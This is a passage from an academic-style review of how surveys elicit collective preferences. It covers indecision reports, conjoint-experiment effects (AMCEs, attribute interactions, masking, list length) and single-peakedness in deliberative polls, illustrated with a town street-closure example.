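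When people can report indecision, they often do. In *Indecision Modeling* (2020), 62 participants chose between kidney patients or answered that a coin should decide, and they chose the coin in 275 of 930 answers, or about 30%. Another 60 participants had to pick a patient, and the patient most people preferred got 83% of their votes. In the first group, that patient got 89% of the votes if coin tosses are left out, and 77% if each counts as half a vote for each patient. Neither way of counting reproduces the forced answers, and the study rejects both statistically. If the two groups were otherwise alike, people who would have asked for a coin toss chose the more popular patient about 71% of the time when they had to decide. Forced answers therefore give some information about which way undecided people lean, but they don't show how many people were undecided.

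Flanigan and Si used simulations to estimate what this costs. Each simulated person had private weights on five features and chose among candidates for some benefit. The model they fitted assumed ordinary Bradley-Terry answers, but undecided people in fact answered in one of three other ways:

| How undecided people answer | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
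| Follow their most important feature | 1.1% | 17% |
| Pick the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

Each loss is a fraction of the utility at stake in the choice among candidates. On average, the fitted model's choices were almost as good as those made with the true weights, but in the worst cases they were much worse.

Reports of indecision also made learning faster. With moderate amounts of indecision, a learner that used these reports had an error in the weights below 0.05 after about 25 questions, on a scale where the largest possible error is 2. After 100 questions its error was 0.014, compared with 0.16 for a learner with forced answers and 0.34 for one that threw away undecided answers. The learner with forced answers did worse even though the simulated people resolved their indecision exactly as Bradley-Terry assumes. An "undecided" answer is informative because it means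 the weights nearly balance or the differences hardly matter. Asking people which of the two applied made almost no difference.

These gains come from simulated people who report their indecision accurately. Real people might say they are undecided to avoid thinking, as Flanigan and Si acknowledge. Their learner also selected each question to be as informative as possible, so the advantage may be smaller in a fixed survey. Forcing an answer worked better when the simulated people were undecided about nearly every choice.

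### Asking for priorities directly

If people only consider one case at a time, their reports of indecision can't reveal a preference for equal treatment or proportionality. To learn about such preferences, Flanigan and Si propose asking people to describe in words how the rule should and shouldn't behave. A researcher would turn each stated priority into a formula that scores whole rules, then use answers about single cases to estimate how much each priority matters. In the example of the two grants, a researcher who knew that the person wanted a 60:40 split could recognise the slight lean towards residents as a sign of proportionality. A perfectly inseparable priority leaves no such sign in answers about single cases, so the researcher would also have to ask about whole rules, for instance whether the person would accept more deaths overall in return for equal treatment.

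Nobody has yet shown that this works with real participants. Translating words into formulas is difficult because "save as many people as possible" could mean doing so in most cases or in every case. The wording of questions about general principles is also open to the same objection that Awad and colleagues raised against "treat equally". Somebody who writes that the car should ignore age still has to say whether it should stay on course, alternate or choose at random.

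## What conjoint experiments show about attribute lists

Conjoint experiments are a good test of how much a description matters, because the researcher can add or remove an attribute and see how people's choices change. Respondents usually see several pairs of randomly drawn profiles in a row. In *Ranked-choice conjoint experiments*, Robinson, Ahrenshop and Kosmidis (2026) asked Americans about federal budgets. Each budget could decrease, maintain or increase spending in each of five areas, including education and the military, which makes 243 possible budgets.

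In symbols, the AMCE of raising education spending, relative to cutting it, is

$$\text{AMCE}(t_1,t_0)=\mathbb{E}\big[Y(t_1,\text{rest},\text{rival})-Y(t_0,\text{rest},\text{rival})\big],$$

where $Y$ is 1 if the person picks the profile and 0 otherwise, $t_1$ and $t_0$ are the two values of the attribute, "rest" stands for the profile's other attributes, and "rival" is the profile next to it. The average runs over people, other attributes and rivals. A researcher can estimate it by simple subtraction, as in the earlier example of university degrees, because the random draws give budgets with an increase, on average, the same other spending and the same rivals as budgets with a cut.

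Researchers usually estimate all the AMCEs in a single linear regression, with a separate weight for each value of each attribute except a reference value. The fitted model is a linear reward over categories, so its top-ranked profile is always the one that combines the best value of every attribute. That ranking can be wrong when people's preference for a value of one attribute depends on the values of the others.

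### What averaging hides

Suppose a town is considering whether to close its street at weekends and whether to build a car park nearby. People dislike a closure that leaves them nowhere to park, and they dislike paying for a car park that nobody needs. Everyone rates the four packages like this:

| | No car park | Car park |
|---|---|---|
| Street stays open | 8 | 2 |
| Weekend closure | 2 | 8 |

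The closure raises the rating by 6 with a car park and lowers it by 6 without one, so its average effect is 0. The car park's average effect is also 0. A researcher who looked only at these averages would think nobody cared about either proposal, and a score that adds them up gives every package a 5.

AMCEs calculated from choices miss the pattern, just as those calculated from ratings do. If people always pick the package they rate higher and toss a coin when two are equal, each package rated 8 wins 75% of its contests against a randomly drawn package and each package rated 2 wins 25%, but both AMCEs are still zero.

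An interaction term recovers the pattern. Let $x_1$ be 1 if the street closes and $x_2$ be 1 if the town builds the car park. Then

$$r=8-6x_1-6x_2+12x_1x_2$$

reproduces all four ratings. The last term adds 12 points only when a package includes both measures.

Leaving out the interaction between the two measures can do worse than produce a tie. If people rate the closure with a car park at 7 instead of 8, both average effects become −0.5. Adding these effects gives a score of 5.25 for the package with neither measure, 4.75 for each package with one, and 4.25 for the package with both, so the package people rated second-best comes last. A town would probably have to offer that package to close the street and keep everyone reasonably happy.

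Researchers often leave interactions out because estimating them takes so much data. Six attributes with four values each have 18 average effects but 135 interactions between pairs of values, plus any interactions among three or more attributes. With two equally common values per attribute, an interaction like the one above has twice the standard error of an average effect, so estimating it as precisely takes four times as many answers. Researchers can learn more from each respondent by asking for rankings, since ranking four profiles reveals six pairwise preferences, while choosing between two reveals one. Robinson and colleagues found that ranking three profiles instead of choosing between two shrank the standard errors of AMCEs by 12–13%, and that ranking six shrank them by up to 55%, with much the same estimates. But estimating an average effect of zero more precisely still doesn't reveal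 the interaction.

Interactions also make the AMCE depend on which packages the researcher shows. If a share $p$ of the packages include a car park, the average effect of the closure on ratings is

$$6p-6(1-p)=12p-6.$$

It is 4.8 if nine in ten packages include the car park and −4.8 if only one in ten does, although nobody's opinion has changed.

In an experiment by the political scientists Ono and Burden, 1,583 people each compared ten pairs of candidates described by 13 attributes. Respondents were only 0.09 percentage points less likely to choose a candidate for the US Congress if she was a woman, which is practically no effect. But the design made every value of an attribute equally likely, so two-thirds of the Republican candidates were neutral on abortion or supported abortion rights. De la Cuesta, Egami and Imai point out in *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis* that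 only 3 of 296 real Republican legislators held one of those positions. When they weighted the profiles to resemble actual members of Congress, women had a disadvantage as Republicans and an advantage as Democrats.

This kind of reweighting matters only if the attribute interacts with others. It made little difference for presidential candidates, where de la Cuesta and colleagues found little interaction. Most researchers don't check whether it matters. Of the conjoint articles the team reviewed, 88% gave all values an equal chance of appearing.

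### When an attribute stands in for another

If a profile gives a candidate's party but not the candidate's positions, people use the party to guess the positions. The measured effect of party then partly reflects the effect of the omitted positions. In *Beyond the breaking point?*, Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2019) call this masking.

In the simplest case, where effects just add up, the AMCE of attribute $A$ when the list omits attribute $B$ is

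$$a+b\,m.$$

Here $a$ is the effect of $A$ when the list includes $B$, $b$ is the effect of $B$, and $m$ is how much more likely people think $B$ is when they see $A$. Suppose that belonging to the respondent's party is worth 5 percentage points in itself, that sharing the respondent's view on abortion is worth 20, and that people think candidates of their own party are 70 points more likely to share that view. The AMCE of party is then $5+0.7\times20=19$ points if the list omits the abortion attribute and 5 points if it includes it.

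Bansak and colleagues stress that both figures are valid estimates, because random assignment isolates how party affects choices given each particular list. The 19 would be useful for predicting an election in which voters know little beyond the party label. The 5 would be useful for finding out whether voters care about party for its own sake, and it would be a mistake to use the 19 for that purpose.

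Masking can also hide a compromise. On the street with four plans, everyone gives a weekend closure a 7, while residents give a closure on two weekdays a 3 and traders give it a 2. A survey might describe the option only as "two car-free days". If residents think there is a 90% chance that this means weekends, the option is worth 6.6 to them. If traders think the chance is 30%, it is worth 3.5 to them. The town would then see a proposal that residents like and traders don't, although both groups would give it a 7 if they knew it meant weekends.

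Listing a missing attribute doesn't always help, because sometimes the real choice omits it too. In many American cities, local ballots don't give the candidates' parties. Aklin, Goplerud and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation*, discuss an experiment on candidates' race in such an election. If the profiles include party, they differ from what voters see. If they omit it, race may appear to matter when people are reacting to the party they infer from it. Running both versions and comparing the AMCEs doesn't solve the problem, because the difference also includes any interaction between race and party.

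Aklin and colleagues therefore add another experiment, in which a separate group sees the same kind of profiles and only guesses each candidate's party. In their study of mayoral candidates, much of the effect of race came from inferences about party, which made Democratic respondents considerably more favourable to nonwhite candidates and Republican respondents considerably less favourable. Political experience helped candidates directly, and little of its effect came from guesses about party. The method needs stronger assumptions than randomisation alone can guarantee, but it shows what people infer from a short description.

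### Adding relevant attributes

When experimenters add relevant attributes to the list, the original ones usually matter less. In one experiment that de la Cuesta and colleagues reanalyse, the political scientist Peterson showed 1,059 people each candidate's party along with one, three, five, seven or nine other attributes. The more attributes people saw, the less they favoured their own party. Adding positions on abortion and government spending reduced the effect of party more than adding race and gender did. Masking would explain this well, since people can guess a candidate's view on abortion from the party label much better than they can guess the candidate's gender.

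In *Generalization Problems in Experiments Involving Multi-dimensional Decisions*, Fu and Li (2024) similarly found that, across 67 earlier experiments, a candidate's gender tended to have a smaller effect when the profiles had more attributes. They then assigned 1,200 Americans to lists of two, four, six, eight or ten attributes. The effect again tended to shrink as the lists got longer, though it was unexpectedly large with eight attributes.

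They explain this by attention instead of guesswork. In their model, each attribute has a weight in real decisions, and the weights add up to 1. An experiment that shows only $k$ of the attributes leads people to divide all of their attention among those, which multiplies each effect by

$$\delta=\frac{1}{\alpha_1+\dots+\alpha_k},$$

where $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_k$ are the real-life weights of the attributes on the list. If these make up 40% of what people normally consider, the experiment exaggerates every effect by a factor of 2.5. The order of importance stays the same, so a researcher could still tell which attribute matters most. But Fu and Li also show that if unusual values attract extra attention, an effect can even change direction.

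Their own experiment cannot separate attention from masking. The shortest list contained only gender and age, and the next one added education and tax policy. When the profile omitted tax policy, respondents may have guessed a candidate's view on taxes from the candidate's gender. Every longer list also contained specific new information, so we cannot tell whether the length or the content caused the difference.

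Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, measured the guesses directly. They call two versions of a description information equivalent if changing the attribute of interest leaves people's beliefs about the background unchanged. In their main experiment, 3,080 Americans read about a country developing nuclear weapons, described either as a democracy or as not a democracy. They then answered questions about ten background facts, including the country's region, wealth and main religion. Most of the questions were about the situation ten years earlier, to rule out the possibility that the form of government had caused these things.

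With a short description, calling the country a democracy changed people's beliefs about all ten facts. For example, people thought a democracy was more likely to be rich, mostly Christian and allied with the United States. A longer description that stated the country's alliances, trade and military strength reduced the differences in beliefs about alliances and trade, and about closely related matters such as joint military exercises. But large differences remained for region, wealth, religion, race and oil reserves, which the text didn't mention. Adding an attribute therefore mainly corrects guesses about that attribute and closely related ones.

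A version with a story worked better than the longer list. In the story, an officer shot at the president of a fragile democracy. Either the president survived and the country remained democratic, or the president died and the army took over. Because luck decided the outcome, respondents could infer little else from the form of government, and their background beliefs differed much less between the two outcomes. This was true even for alliances and trade, which the longer list had stated outright. But a comparable story is hard to think of for an attribute such as race.

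In this case, the inaccurate guesses didn't change the main conclusion. People were less willing to use force against a democracy in all three versions. A coarse description can therefore be enough to answer a coarse question correctly, even if it changes people's beliefs about ten other things. Dafoe and colleagues also warn against specifying everything, because a very detailed description can become implausible, such as one of a Western European democracy governed by Sharia law.

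### The burden of a long list

Long lists may also overload respondents and lead them to satisfice, which means saving effort by skimming, ignoring attributes or using shortcuts. To measure this, Bansak and colleagues needed to add attributes that respondents don't connect with the ones under study, because adding relevant attributes would also change the AMCEs through masking.

The first experiment had two stages and used four core attributes of candidates for the US Senate: party, position on same-sex marriage, position on health care, and age. In the first stage, 2,489 people saw only these attributes and guessed 16 others. An attribute qualified as a filler if no difference in a core attribute shifted the guesses about it by more than 7 percentage points, and five qualified. In the second stage, other people chose between candidates described by the four core attributes and up to 35 fillers.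 Only the first five fillers had passed the test; the researchers assumed that the rest were also unrelated to the core attributes.

The candidates' fillers were mostly trivia, such as the name of a famous relative. A second experiment, on hotel rooms, used fillers that people might care about, such as what the pillows were made of. In this one, 18 of 38 attributes passed the test. The table shows AMCEs in percentage points:

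| Core attribute | No fillers | With fillers | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate of own party, Mechanical Turk sample | 19.8 | 14.7 (lowest estimate) | 26% |
| Candidate shares view on same-sex marriage, Mechanical Turk sample | 22.8 | 19.0 (lowest estimate) | 17% |
| Candidate of own party, second sample | 19.7 | 14.6 (25 fillers) | 26% |
| Candidate shares view on same-sex marriage, second sample | 19.0 | 12.2 (35 fillers) | 36% |
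| Candidate shares view on health care, second sample | 14.6 | 9.0 (25 fillers) | 38% |
| Room has ocean view | 17.5 | 8.2 (18 fillers) | 53% |
| Room has king bed and small couch | 9.8 | 3.7 (18 fillers) | 62% |
| Room has paid fast internet, not free standard | −30.3 | −13.1 (18 fillers) | 57% |

In the experiment on candidates, the core attributes together also became detectably but modestly worse at predicting choices. Bansak and colleagues conclude that conjoint experiments hold up well as attributes are added. Few studies use more than ten attributes, and with six filler attributes, the hotel attributes that mattered kept at least two-thirds of their original effects. Effects also shrank at similar rates, so their order stayed the same.

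These experiments are good evidence that long lists burden respondents fairly little, but they can't show whether adding relevant detail would have given a more accurate picture of people's preferences. The design excluded, as far as possible, any attribute that would have corrected a respondent's guess, so a list with 35 irrelevant attributes imposed the burden of a detailed description without its benefits.

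The losses for hotel rooms probably overstate the decline in attention. Suppose someone always prefers an ocean view and nothing else varies. The AMCE of the view is then 50 points. If the internet connection also varies and this person cares more about that, they choose by the view only when both rooms have the same connection. The AMCE falls to 25 points, even though the person read everything carefully. Meaningful filler attributes dilute the effects of the core attributes like this, whereas trivia about candidates shouldn't. However, the effects on ratings of individual rooms fell about as much, which dilution explains less easily unless people spread a fixed rating scale over more attributes.

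Bansak and colleagues advise researchers to choose attributes with masking and realism in mind and not to worry much about the length of the list. That leaves open which attributes to include. Software can now use a language model to suggest some, but *From Prompts to Preferences*, which presents such a tool, warns that the suggestions may sound plausible and still omit important dimensions or merge related ones. A model trained on general text may suggest the attributes that people usually argue about and miss the detail that could make a compromise possible.

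### More values for one attribute

Researchers can also make a description finer by dividing an attribute into more values. If a survey describes the street only as open or closed all week, adding "two days" and "four days" gives people a middle option, but it also tends to make the attribute look more important.

Describing an attribute with more levels can make it seem more important, even when its range stays the same. Market researchers call this the number-of-levels effect. They usually measure an attribute's importance by the gap in estimated utility between its best and worst values, which shouldn't change much when values are added in between. But Orme and Hewett, in *Number of Levels Effect in CBC*, report that studies in the 1980s and 1990s found price to be significantly more important with four levels than with two over the same range. Verlegh, Schifferstein and Wittink, in *Range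 And Number-Of-Levels Effects In Derived And Stated Measures Of Attribute Importance*, found that adding two intermediate levels raised importance in a conjoint study about as much as tripling the range did. Of the five measures of importance they tested, all were sensitive to the range, but only two were sensitive to the number of levels.

Part of the explanation may be arithmetic. *Comparing Derived Importance Weights Across Attributes* (1982) discusses an argument by Currim, Weinberg and Wittink that, when people rank profiles, a three-level attribute has a higher minimum weight than a two-level one. For example, suppose a trader cares most about having a car park and, after that, wants as few closures as possible. If the street can only be open or closed all week, the trader ranks four plans, scored from 4 for the best to 1 for the worst. Plans with a car park average 3.5 and plans without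 one average 1.5, a gap of 2. The gap between an open street and a closed one is 1, so closures account for a third of the two gaps combined. If a two-day closure is added as a third option, there are six plans, scored from 6 to 1, and the gaps become 3 for the car park and 2 for closures. Closures' share rises from 33% to 40%, even though the trader's preferences are the same.

Wittink, Krishnamurthi and Reibstein (1990), in *The Effect of Differences in the Number of Attribute Levels in Conjoint Results*, found that the effect was just as strong with ratings, which don't force scores apart like this. If arithmetic were the only cause, the effect should be weaker with ratings, so the result suggests that the way people respond also contributes. According to Verlegh and colleagues, people tend to spread their impressions and answers evenly over the available scale, so extra values in the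 middle push the extremes apart. De Wilde, Cooke and Janiszewski (2008), in *Attentional Contrast during Sequential Judgments*, attribute the effect to attention. In eight profiles, each value of a two-level attribute can appear four times, but each value of a four-level attribute appears only twice. The rarer values seem more novel, and people pay more attention to them.

Whatever the cause, this is a drawback of finer descriptions. A town that offers four degrees of closure but only two options for parking may conclude that people care more about closures than they do. Giving both attributes the same number of values would be fairer, but some attributes, such as whether to build a car park at all, have only two natural values.

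### Vote shares and majorities

Even with a good list, an AMCE combines the preferences of many people, and political scientists disagree about what the result means. Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022), in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?*, object that researchers often interpret AMCEs as the preferences of a majority. They show that an AMCE can point in the opposite direction from the majority's preference, even if every respondent is perfectly rational.

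Suppose a plan can include a weekend street closure, a new bus route, both or neither. The 60 residents care most about getting the bus route, but if two plans have the same bus service, they prefer the one with the closure. The 40 traders care most about keeping the street open, but if two plans both close the street or both keep it open, they prefer the one with the bus route.

| Plan | Rank for residents | Rank for traders | Average vote share | Rivals beaten |
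|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closure and bus | 1 | 3 | 67.5% | 3 |
| Bus only | 2 | 1 | 72.5% | 2 |
| Closure only | 3 | 4 | 27.5% | 1 |
| Neither | 4 | 2 | 32.5% | 0 |

A plan's average vote share is its expected share against a randomly drawn plan, counting a contest against itself as an even split. Plans with a closure average 47.5% and plans without one average 52.5%, so the AMCE of the closure is −5 points. Yet in any vote between two plans that differ only in the closure, the plan with the closure wins by 60 to 40.

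This happens because adding a closure moves a plan up one place for each of the 60 residents but down two places for each of the 40 traders, a net loss of 20 places. Borda count adds up places across voters in the same way. Abramson and colleagues prove that if all attribute values are equally likely, the AMCE is proportional to a difference in Borda scores.

Defenders of the AMCE, including the researchers who introduced it to political science, accept this result but don't consider it a flaw. They say an AMCE measures how an attribute changes a candidate's expected share of the vote, whatever form the voters' preferences take. In the example, a plan with a closure does get 5 points less on average. They also doubt that counting how many voters prefer a single attribute is very informative. Most voters are right-handed and might prefer the right-handed candidate between two otherwise identical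 ones, but handedness would almost never decide a vote.

The reply is sound only if the respondents resemble the voters and the profiles resemble the candidates, which was not the case in the experiment on women in Congress. A higher expected vote share also doesn't always mean a higher chance of winning. The closure lowers a plan's expected vote share by 5 percentage points but raises its chance of winning by 25. If a tie counts as half a win, a plan with the closure wins 62.5% of its contests with randomly drawn plans, and a plan without it wins 37.5%. Under proportional representation a party might care more about its share, but a mayor who needs a majority should include the closure.

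Estimating the chance of winning is much harder than estimating an AMCE. With eight yes-or-no attributes, there are 16,384 possible contests between a profile that has a given attribute and one that lacks it, and the researcher needs to know which profile would win each one. In practice, this requires a model of how the attributes combine, whereas estimating an AMCE requires only two averages.

The AMCE's disagreement with the majority may even help a town that wants a compromise. The AMCE of the bus is 40 points, so adding up the two AMCEs puts "bus only" first, a plan that both groups rank first or second. The traders rank the majority's choice, closure and bus, only third.

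But this result depends on the attribute list, even if nobody changes their mind about the street. Suppose the town adds new benches, which residents care about less than the bus but more than the closure, and which traders hardly care about. The closure now decides a resident's choice less often, and its AMCE drops from −5 to −12.5 points. If the town instead adds a cut in business taxes, which traders care about most and residents hardly care about, the AMCE rises to +5, and adding up the AMCEs now favours the closure.

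## What deliberative polls show about the options people rank

Conjoint experiments vary the description of an outcome and leave respondents to guess what it omits. Deliberative polls give people information and time to discuss it, but ask about the same options before and after. They can therefore show whether better-informed people recognize a compromise among options that someone else wrote.

In *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues describe a deliberative poll held in New Haven, Connecticut, in March 2002. As is usual in such polls, participants received briefing materials, met in moderated small groups, questioned experts, and took the same survey before and after. The organisers interviewed a random sample of 1,032 people from the region. Of these, 133 came for the weekend, earned $200 each, and were randomly assigned to 16 small groups.

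One topic was the local airport, for which participants ranked three options: maintain passenger service, expand it or end it. The other was whether towns should share the property tax they collect from new businesses. Participants ranked four options:

- Each town keeps control of all its revenue.
- Towns try to reach a voluntary agreement to share some of it.
- The state offers incentives to share some of it.
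- The state requires towns to share some of it.

The organisers decided how finely to distinguish outcomes when they wrote these options and the briefing materials, before any group had met. Three of the options mention sharing "some" revenue, so each covers an agreement to share 5% as well as one to share 50%. A small group might have concluded that 20% would suit everybody, but its members had no way to say so in the final ranking. Adding an option halfway through would have made the final ranking of five options hard to compare with the earlier ranking of four.

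### Measuring how well preferences fit one line

One unusual ranking can stop a group's preferences from being single-peaked (falling away on both sides of each person's favourite along a shared line), so researchers measure how close the group comes. List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, define proximity to single-peakedness as

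$$S=\frac{m}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of people and $m$ is the largest number whose rankings all fit the same line. The line can be any order of the options, so the researchers use whichever order fits the most people.

List, Luskin and colleagues (2006), in an earlier version of the same paper, give an example with five people. With street closures as the options, it looks like this:

| Person | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
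|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All week | Weekends | Never |
| 2 | Never | Weekends | All week |
| 3 | Weekends | All week | Never |
| 4 | Weekends | Never | All week |
| 5 | All week | Never | Weekends |

The first four people's rankings fit the order "all week", "weekends", "never". Person 5's ranking does not, perhaps because they think a street with changing rules confuses drivers. No other order fits more than three people, so $S=4/5$.

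With three options and no ties, a ranking fits a line unless it puts the middle option last, so $S$ is the share of people who rank the middle option first or second. $S$ can't fall below 2/3, because at least one option is ranked last by at most a third of the group, and that option can go in the middle. With $k$ options the minimum is $2^{k-1}/k!$, which is 1/3 for four options and 2/15 for five.

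Single-peaked preferences rule out cycles because no option can beat the median person's favourite. The median person is the one in the middle when people are sorted by where their favourites lie on the line. Everyone whose favourite is the same as the median person's, or lies further right, prefers the median favourite to anything on its left, and these people make up at least half the group. The same argument works in the other direction. In the example, the median favourite is a weekend closure, which beats each rival by three votes to two even though person 5's ranking isn't single-peaked.

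A high value of $S$ makes cycles less likely but doesn't exclude them. Suppose 49 people rank the street plans in the order A (all week), C (weekends), B (never), another 49 rank them C, B, A, and two rank them B, A, C. Only two people put C last, so $S=0.98$. Yet A beats C by 51 to 49, C beats B by 98 to 2, and B beats A by 51 to 49. With $S$ this high, a cycle can occur only if two of the three pairwise votes are nearly tied.

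List and colleagues also argue that, when preferences are single-peaked, the majority's choice is an attractive compromise because it is the median person's favourite. But the median person's favourite need not be a middle option. With plans A, B and C, all 100 people on the street fit the line A–C–B, so $S=1$. The median person is one of the 60 residents, who favour A, but the 40 traders rank A last. C would win if 45 people favoured A, 15 favoured C and 40 favoured B. In the New Haven airport case, 81% of participants fit the line expand–maintain–end after deliberation, but about two-thirds put expansion first, so expansion won despite being at one end of the line.

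### Thirteen issues in nine polls

List and colleagues analysed nine deliberative polls that asked for rankings on 13 issues. Electricity companies in Texas had commissioned six of the polls to learn how customers wanted them to meet demand. Three of these also asked about broader goals, such as low cost and environmental quality. The table gives averages where a row covers several polls:

| Issue | Options | $S$ before | $S$ after |
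|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing tax revenue, New Haven | 4 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| Electricity policies, six Texas polls | 4 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Electricity goals, three Texas polls | 4 or 5 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| Airport, New Haven | 3 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Head of state, Australia | 3 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Changes to the monarchy, Britain | 3 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

Across all 13 issues, $S$ rose by 0.10 on average. The whole increase came from the ten issues that had received little or moderate public attention, which rose by an average of 0.13. The average change was −0.006 on the three issues people had already heard a lot about (the airport, the Australian head of state and the British monarchy). List and colleagues expected this, since everyday argument may already have had most of the effect that a weekend of discussion can have.

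The three prominent issues were also the only ones with three options, so $S$ had less room to rise. To allow for this, List and colleagues expressed $S$ as a fraction of the distance from its minimum to 1. On this scale, $S$ still rose by an average of 0.21 for the least prominent issues and fell by 0.01 for the most prominent ones, though three prominent issues is a very small sample.

The chance that two randomly chosen participants had the same first choice was about five percentage points lower on average after deliberation, and it rose on only four of the 13 issues. On revenue sharing it barely changed, from 32% to 31%, even though many more participants' rankings now fit one line. But the share whose first choice was one of the two middle options, voluntary or state-encouraged sharing, rose from 52% to 73%, and a voluntary agreement replaced state incentives as the majority's choice.

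List and colleagues also compared participants who answered many factual questions correctly at the end with those who answered fewer. $S$ rose by 0.15 among the better informed and by 0.05 among the rest, and the better informed had the larger increase on all ten issues with suitable data. On the prominent issues, $S$ rose by 0.08 among the better informed and fell by 0.11 among the rest. This pattern makes it less likely that participants were just copying the rankings of politicians they trusted. But the study didn't randomly assign people to learn more, and those who ended up well informed may have been more educated or more interested from the start.

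The best-fitting line can change, and it doesn't have to mean anything to the participants. In the Australian poll, the line before deliberation put a directly elected president between a president chosen by parliament and the Queen. Afterwards, the president chosen by parliament was in the middle. This order is easier to interpret, since it runs from the most public involvement in choosing the head of state to the least. The share of participants who ranked a president chosen by parliament first rose from 21% to 64%, but $S$ fell, partly because some of the less informed participants still had rankings that fit only the old line.

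Cycles also weren't a practical problem in these polls. On every issue, some option beat or tied each of its rivals even before the discussion. Deliberation changed which option did so on eight of the 13 issues, and this affected the outcome more than any protection against cycles.

### Changing the order of topics

A poll's participants might change their minds because of the news, the briefing materials or conversations at home, so comparing their views before and after the poll can't isolate the effect of the group discussions. Farrar and colleagues therefore randomised the order of topics in the New Haven poll. Eight small groups, with 64 people in total, discussed the airport on Saturday morning and revenue sharing in the afternoon. The other eight, with 68 people, did the reverse. Everyone filled in the questionnaire between the two sessions and again after a final session on Sunday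 that covered both topics.

On revenue sharing, the discussions had a large effect. By the midpoint, $S$ had risen by 0.21 among people who had discussed the topic and by 0.07 among those who had discussed the airport. After the groups switched topics, $S$ rose by 0.21 among those now discussing revenue sharing and fell by 0.02 among the others. Attitudes followed the same pattern. In the second half, people discussing revenue sharing for the first time moved by 0.32 towards non-mandatory sharing and away from local control, on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.09 for the rest.

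On the airport, $S$ changed little in either group. Both groups moved somewhat towards ending passenger service, but mostly before the midpoint, so reading and talking at home probably contributed more to this shift than the organised discussions did.

Farrar and colleagues attribute the contrast to public attention. In the year before the poll, the main local newspaper ran 74 articles on the airport's expansion and mentioned revenue sharing only seven times. Participants also began with less knowledge of revenue sharing, answering 25% of the questions on it correctly, against 39% for the airport. By the end, they answered 60% correctly on revenue sharing and 54% on the airport. Because the order was random, the results are strong evidence that discussion made preferences on revenue sharing more structured. They can't establish why the airport was different, since the two topics also differed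 in their number of options and in many other ways.

### What finer options would do

In both studies, participants ranked the same options before and after deliberating, so the increases in $S$ come from changes in how people ranked a fixed list. Neither study tested whether a more detailed list would have revealed a better compromise.

A finer list could even lower $S$, the measure of shared structure. Suppose the town's poll describes plan C (weekends) and plan D (two weekdays) as "two car-free days". Residents rank all week (A) first, then two days, then never (B). Traders rank them in reverse, so everyone fits one line and $S=1$. Now suppose the poll lists C and D separately, and residents rank the plans A, C, D, B while traders rank them B, C, D, A. A and B must be at the ends of the line, because an option that someone ranks last can't lie between two others. Residents fit only if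 C is next to A, and traders fit only if C is next to B. At most 60 of the 100 people can fit one line, so $S$ drops to 0.6, even though the finer list reveals that everybody prefers C to D.

Longer lists of options can also make cycles more likely. List and colleagues report in the 2006 version that if every possible ranking is equally common and the group is very large, the chance that no option beats all the others is about 9% with three options, 25% with five and 37% with seven. Real preferences are more orderly, so these figures are closer to a worst case than a forecast.

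The Texas polls come closest to comparing coarse and fine options. Five of the companies asked about new fossil fuel plants as a single option, while the sixth, WTU, asked about coal and natural gas separately. Coal is cheaper and dirtier, so a customer might well accept gas as a compromise but not coal. $S$ rose by 0.12 in the WTU poll and by 0.05 to 0.16 in the others. This is weak evidence about granularity, because WTU served different customers and dropped the option of buying electricity from elsewhere to make room for the extra one.

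A better test would randomise the descriptions, as Farrar and colleagues randomised the topics. In New Haven, half the groups could have ranked a voluntary agreement to share "some" revenue, while the other half ranked separate agreements to share 10% and 40%. If the detailed version gained support from people who had rejected the vague one, the vague description had obscured a compromise they would accept. If support fell sharply, people had probably backed "some" because each of them imagined a different amount, much like the two groups who wanted Mongin's bridge.

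A shared line can also hide a trade. Suppose the town is considering a weekend closure, which residents want, and a tax cut for shops, which traders want:

| Package | Value to each resident | Value to each trader |
|---|---|---|
| Closure only | 5 | −2 |
| Both | 3 | 3 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Tax cut only | −2 | 5 |

After a weekend of discussion, everyone might agree that the main question is how far the town should favour residents over traders. On that scale, the closure alone is at one end and the tax cut alone is at the other. "Both" and "neither" fall at the same point in the middle because each treats the two groups alike, although all 100 people prefer "both" to "neither". By agreeing on a single dimension, people have adopted a description too coarse to distinguish the trade that would benefit both groups from doing nothing.

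### Does agreement on a dimension make preferences coherent?

List and colleagues distinguish agreement on what to do from "meta-agreement", which is agreement on what the choice is about. They suggest that deliberation produces single-peaked preferences in three steps. Participants first settle on a common dimension, such as cost against environmental quality, and then agree where each option lies on it. Finally, each person picks a favourite point and ranks the options by their distance from it.

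Ottonelli and Porello (2012), in *On the elusive notion of meta-agreement*, reply that these steps require at least as much consensus as agreeing on a ranking would, and leave little room for pluralism. People with different values must come to see the choice in the same terms. Sahrani (2025), summarising their argument in *Modelling Meta-Agreement through Deliberation*, writes that the dimension must also set two opposed considerations against each other. If someone accepts both, balance between them becomes a further consideration, and the problem no longer has a single dimension. This makes it harder to look for compromises, since people who value balance are the kind who might propose them.

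The final step isn't required either. Roy and Abou Zeid (2023) point out in *Meta-agreement and Rational Single-Peaked Preferences* that it can be rational to like two goods separately but not together. In the street closure example, person 5 can agree with everyone else about which plan closes the street for longer and still prefer either extreme to a mixture.

Rafiee Rad and Roy (2021), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, use simulations to argue that deliberation can even create cycles. Sahrani explains and replicates the version of their model without ties. Participants announce their rankings one at a time. Whenever someone announces a ranking $s$, each listener replaces their own ranking $r$ with the ranking $r'$ that makes

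$$b\,d(r,r')^2+(1-b)\,d(s,r')^2$$

as small as possible. Here $d$ is the distance between two rankings, and $b$ is the listener's bias towards their own view. One of the model's three distance measures depends on how many pairs of options the two rankings put in a different order.

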